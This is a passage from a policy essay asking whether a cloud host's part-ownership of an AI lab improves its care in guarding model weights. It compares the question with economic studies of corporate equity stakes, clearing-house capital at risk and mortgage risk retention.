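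Outsiders also learn about security mainly when it fails. The Review Board could describe Microsoft's old key and missing controls because Microsoft and its competitors answered its questions. No similar body has published a review of the systems that hold a lab's weights, and the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a frontier AI company with access like an employee's, would partly address this lack of outside scrutiny. An evaluator at Anthropic could confirm when a training run was due to start, but could inspect the host's door records only with the host's permission.

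A fairer test would compare how one host treats two labs. Microsoft owns 24% of OpenAI and less than 5% of Anthropic, and rents machines to both. The attackers, login system and general security culture would be much the same for each lab. If Microsoft vetted technicians more strictly or reported suspicious activity faster for OpenAI, the difference would be harder to attribute to Microsoft's size. The test would be imperfect because OpenAI is a much bigger customer and Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's weights, but an auditor with access to both contracts could run it.

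## What part-ownership has done to care and risk in other industries

Nobody outside the companies can yet compare how a host treats a lab it partly owns with how it treats other labs. Economists have made similar comparisons in other industries, where records are better. Some studied companies that bought shares in a business partner, and others studied clearing houses and mortgage lenders, which pass on most of a risk but keep part of it. These studies measured profits, shortfalls and bad loans, so their relevance depends on how closely each business resembles a host guarding model weights.

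### Companies that own part of a business partner

*Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (Allen and Phillips, 2000) covers 402 cases from 1980 to 1991 in which a non-financial company acquired at least 5% of a listed US company and kept the shares for at least two years. The median stake was 14%, close to Amazon's 14.7% of Anthropic. In 150 cases the two companies also worked together, most often on research.

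When the purchase became public, the shares of these partners rose by 9.1% more than market movements would explain, compared with 5.5% where the two companies had no joint business. From the year before the purchase to the third year after it, the partners' spending on equipment and research grew by a median of 58% relative to similar companies, compared with 13% for the rest. The partners' cash flow improved by 36% in research-heavy industries and 3% elsewhere.

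Research contracts are hard to write because nobody can specify an invention in advance. A company may also hesitate to buy specialised equipment for a partner that could later demand better terms. An equity stake reduces that worry. A cloud company deciding whether to build a separate facility for one lab faces a similar choice. Stakes that came with a board seat did no better than those without one, and investment grew somewhat less when there was a board seat. That fits the argument that a financial interest can change a company's behaviour without giving it a vote.

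The main weakness of Allen and Phillips's study is that every company in the sample had a large corporate shareholder, so they relied on an earlier study to judge what alliances achieve without shares. That study found an average share-price gain of 0.6%. The partners' shares had also outperformed comparable shares by 8.8% in the year before the purchase, so the buyers may have picked companies that were already doing well. Higher profits are also little evidence of care, because a host could help a lab grow quickly while guarding its weights badly.

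Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006), in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, examined more than 10,000 customer–supplier relationships to see whether the customer owned shares in the supplier. Contracts that left important matters open helped to explain who bought a stake, as did frictions in financial markets, which can make it hard for a supplier to raise money elsewhere. Both conditions probably apply to the labs. However, the study covered customers that own part of a supplier, while a cloud host is mainly a supplier that owns part of its customer.

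Relationships lasted significantly longer when one company held a stake in the other, which Fee and colleagues took as a sign that ownership helps bond the two. The later paper *Overlapping Ownership along the Supply Chain* cites their work as showing that stakes "mitigate supply chain conflicts", but the length of a relationship is only indirect evidence of less conflict. Companies may buy shares in partners they already expect to keep, and a customer may stay because leaving has become too expensive. A cloud company can more easily justify building a secure facility for a lab if the relationship will be long, but critics of the stakes would take a long relationship as a sign that the lab can't leave.

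### Clearing houses

A clearing house is a closer match than an ordinary business partner because its main job is to manage a risk for others. When two banks agree a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, the clearing house steps between them and must pay one if the other fails. It protects itself by taking a deposit, called initial margin, from each bank.

To set the deposit, the clearing house must judge how far prices could move and how long it would take to close a failed bank's trades. Regulators lack much of the information needed to make these judgements, so they give only broad guidelines. Larger deposits make trading more expensive, so the clearing house has a commercial reason to keep them low. A cloud host is in much the same position when it vets its technicians.

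If a bank defaults, the clearing house first uses that bank's deposit and its contribution to a shared fund. It then loses a set amount of its own capital, called its "skin in the game", before it uses the other banks' money. In September 2018 a trader named Einar Aas defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing with losses far larger than his deposit. The losses used up the capital the clearing house had at risk, and other members had to bear significant losses too.

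Huang and Takáts (2024), in *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*, tested whether clearing houses with more of their own capital at risk set members' deposits more carefully. They used public disclosures from 39 clearing-house groups, covering 120 product lines from late 2015 to the end of 2018. The average capital at risk was $39 million, against $9 billion of deposits. More capital at risk went with fewer or smaller shortfalls on all five measures of how often, and by how much, losses exceeded a deposit. The analysis follows each product line over time and adjusts for market conditions in each quarter, so permanent differences between clearing houses can't explain the result.

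The design also separates the effect of the slice from that of the house's general incentive to stay in business. The slice pays only for defaults, while the house's other capital, about 35 times as large on average, covers things like operational losses. In a 2020 version of the paper, Huang and Takáts used profit as a proxy for franchise value, which is what the house would lose if its business disappeared. When they included the slice, the other capital and profit in the same calculation, a larger slice still predicted fewer shortfalls. Profit did not predict shortfalls, and the results for the other capital were mixed.

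Profit made no visible difference to how the clearing houses behaved. This counts somewhat against the sceptic's view that a host is careful mainly because a theft would damage its wider business, since profit is a rough equivalent of that wider business. But profit is a crude measure, and a clearing house with few competitors may fear losing customers less than a cloud company does.

The evidence that the slice matters is fairly weak. On three of the five measures, the link passed only the loosest standard test, which allows a 10% risk of mistaking chance for a pattern. Together, the slice and the other factors explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of shortfalls. Huang and Takáts don't state the units behind their estimates, so a reader can't work out how many shortfalls an extra $10 million would prevent. They also warn that the causation could run the other way, since a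 house that trusts its own models may put up more capital to show its confidence.

If a clearing house puts up more of its own capital, its member banks could take more risk because that capital shields their shared fund, just as a lab might take less care if its cloud host is careful. Huang and Takáts partly avoid this problem by counting shortfalls, which reflect any extra risk the banks have already taken.

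A clearing house loses its slice of capital only through the kind of failure it is supposed to prevent, but a host's shares in a lab can also lose value because of a poor product launch or a leak by the lab's own staff. A closer equivalent would be a fixed sum that the host forfeits if weights leave through its part of the data centre. Even the clearing house's slice doesn't cover hacking, which would presumably count as an operational loss.

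### Lenders that kept part of the risk

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders sold many of their mortgages to a sponsor, often an investment bank, which pooled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' repayments. A lender that has sold a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can afford it. The sponsor usually kept the part of the pool that took the first losses, so a lender in the same corporate group as the sponsor had more to lose from bad loans.

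*Works of Friction?* (Demiroglu and James, 2009) compared 526 deals from 2003 to 2007, all backed by loans for which borrowers often gave little proof of income. By August 2009, losses from defaults had reached 2.1% of the loan pool in deals where the sponsor's own group had made all the loans, and 4.4% where unrelated lenders had made them.

However, the unrelated lenders' loans were also riskier on paper. After adjusting for differences such as credit scores and falling house prices, Demiroglu and James put the gap at 0.76 percentage points, about a third of the raw difference and 23% of the average loss. *Mortgage-Backed Securities*, James's 2010 letter for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, presented the 2.1% and 4.4% figures as if they were already adjusted. The draft shows that they are simple averages, so quoting the difference between them as the effect of ownership overstates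 that effect about threefold.

For hosts, the most useful finding is that the effect was stronger in deals with more loans that lacked full documents, where an investor had to trust the lender's own checks, as one would expect if part-ownership encourages care. The pattern also held for earlier deals measured in July 2006, before the housing crash. The published version, *How Important is Having Skin in the Game?* (Demiroglu and James, 2012), again found fewer defaults when the lender was affiliated with the sponsor or with the servicer, the company that collects repayments. A servicer's care continues for years, so it may be a better comparison for guarding weights than a single check on a borrower.

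James noted that the sponsors had kept 3% or less of each deal, and concluded that the 5% share Congress required in 2010 would probably reduce losses significantly. A 14.7% stake in a lab is larger but may not be enough, because the two kinds of share work differently. A sponsor that keeps the $30 million first-loss piece of a $1 billion pool bears all of the loss if defaults cost $21 million. If they cost $44 million, it bears $30 million, or 68%. A host that owns 14.7% of a lab bears 14.7% of the owners' losses, whatever their size.

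For small losses, a 3% first-loss piece can give a much stronger incentive than a 14.7% shareholding. For very large losses, the shareholding gives the stronger incentive, because the sponsor stops losing money once its first-loss piece is gone. A host could take on a similar risk by agreeing to pay the first few billion dollars of a lab's losses from a theft, which is far more than standard cloud terms require.

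Demiroglu and James compared lenders inside and outside the sponsor's corporate group, so their result isn't directly about minority stakes or the size of a share. Begley and Purnanandam's *Design of Financial Securities* (2016) found that mortgage securities performed better when the sponsor held a larger first-loss piece. But sponsors who knew their loans were good may have been more willing to keep more of them, so cause and effect are hard to separate, as they are with the clearing houses.

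Not every study favours ownership. Demiroglu and James cite work by Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina on pools of company loans, which found that loans made by the pool's own sponsor were more likely to be downgraded later. One explanation is that a sponsor checks loans again when it buys them from an unrelated lender, but not when it made them itself. A stake could weaken security in a similar way if the lab came to regard its host as a partner and stopped checking the host's work.

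An owner can also get rid of its exposure without telling anyone. Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019), in *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, studied pools of commercial mortgages. Insiders who were supposed to hold the first-loss piece sold some of it to vehicles that repackaged it, and other investors couldn't see the sales. When insiders sold more, the supposedly safer securities in the same pool were more likely to default. Sales within 12 months to vehicles affiliated with the insiders accounted for the whole effect.

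Congress responded to this kind of risk by forbidding sponsors to hedge or transfer the share they must keep. Once Amazon's own restriction on selling Anthropic shares ends, no such rule will stop it from selling them or buying protection against a fall in their price. A lab that had counted on the stake to keep its host careful might not find out right away.

### How far the comparisons reach

| | Business partner | Clearing house | Loan sponsor | Investing host |
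|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that outsiders struggle to check | Joint research | Setting deposits | Checking borrowers | Guarding weights |
| Share of a small loss | Median stake of 14% | All of it, once the defaulter's money is gone | All of it, up to about 3% of the pool | 14.7% for Amazon in Anthropic |
| How often researchers can observe results | Every year | About 13 shortfalls a year per product line | Monthly, across whole pools of loans | No confirmed theft |
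| Main source of losses | Competition and failed projects | Price swings | Borrowers who can't pay | People trying to steal |

It is hard to learn the same things about hosts because thefts are rare. In the earlier estimates, a host with no shares had a 2.2% chance of a theft and a host with a 14.7% stake had a 1.4% chance. If those were yearly risks, a standard statistical test would need more than 4,000 years of records from each kind of host to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

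Huang and Takáts could study clearing houses because a house can survive hundreds of shortfalls, and international standards require it to publish the numbers every quarter. Hosts have similar near misses, such as when an intruder hired to test security reaches a server room or a technician opens a machine without a work order. If hosts reported these on a common basis, within a few years a researcher could compare those with and without stakes. No rule requires this reporting for the data centres that hold frontier models.

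Also, unlike a borrower who loses her job, an intelligence service will look for the host, or the layer of the data centre, that is easiest to break into. Extra care at one host may then move the attack elsewhere without preventing it. The 23% reduction in mortgage losses is therefore no guide to how much a stake would reduce theft by a government. The comparison is more reasonable for dishonest technicians and ordinary criminals, whom routine vetting and prompt attention to alarms can stop.

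Governments set minimums for some of these retained shares. American law set the 5% minimum for mortgage sponsors, and European rules require a clearing house's slice to equal at least a quarter of its operational capital, though most houses already hold more. Huang and Takáts stop short of recommending a higher minimum, because it might raise deposits and discourage companies from hedging their risks. Both rules make a company bear more of its customers' losses, but they do not make it pay for harm to people outside the deal, and neither would a required stake in a lab.
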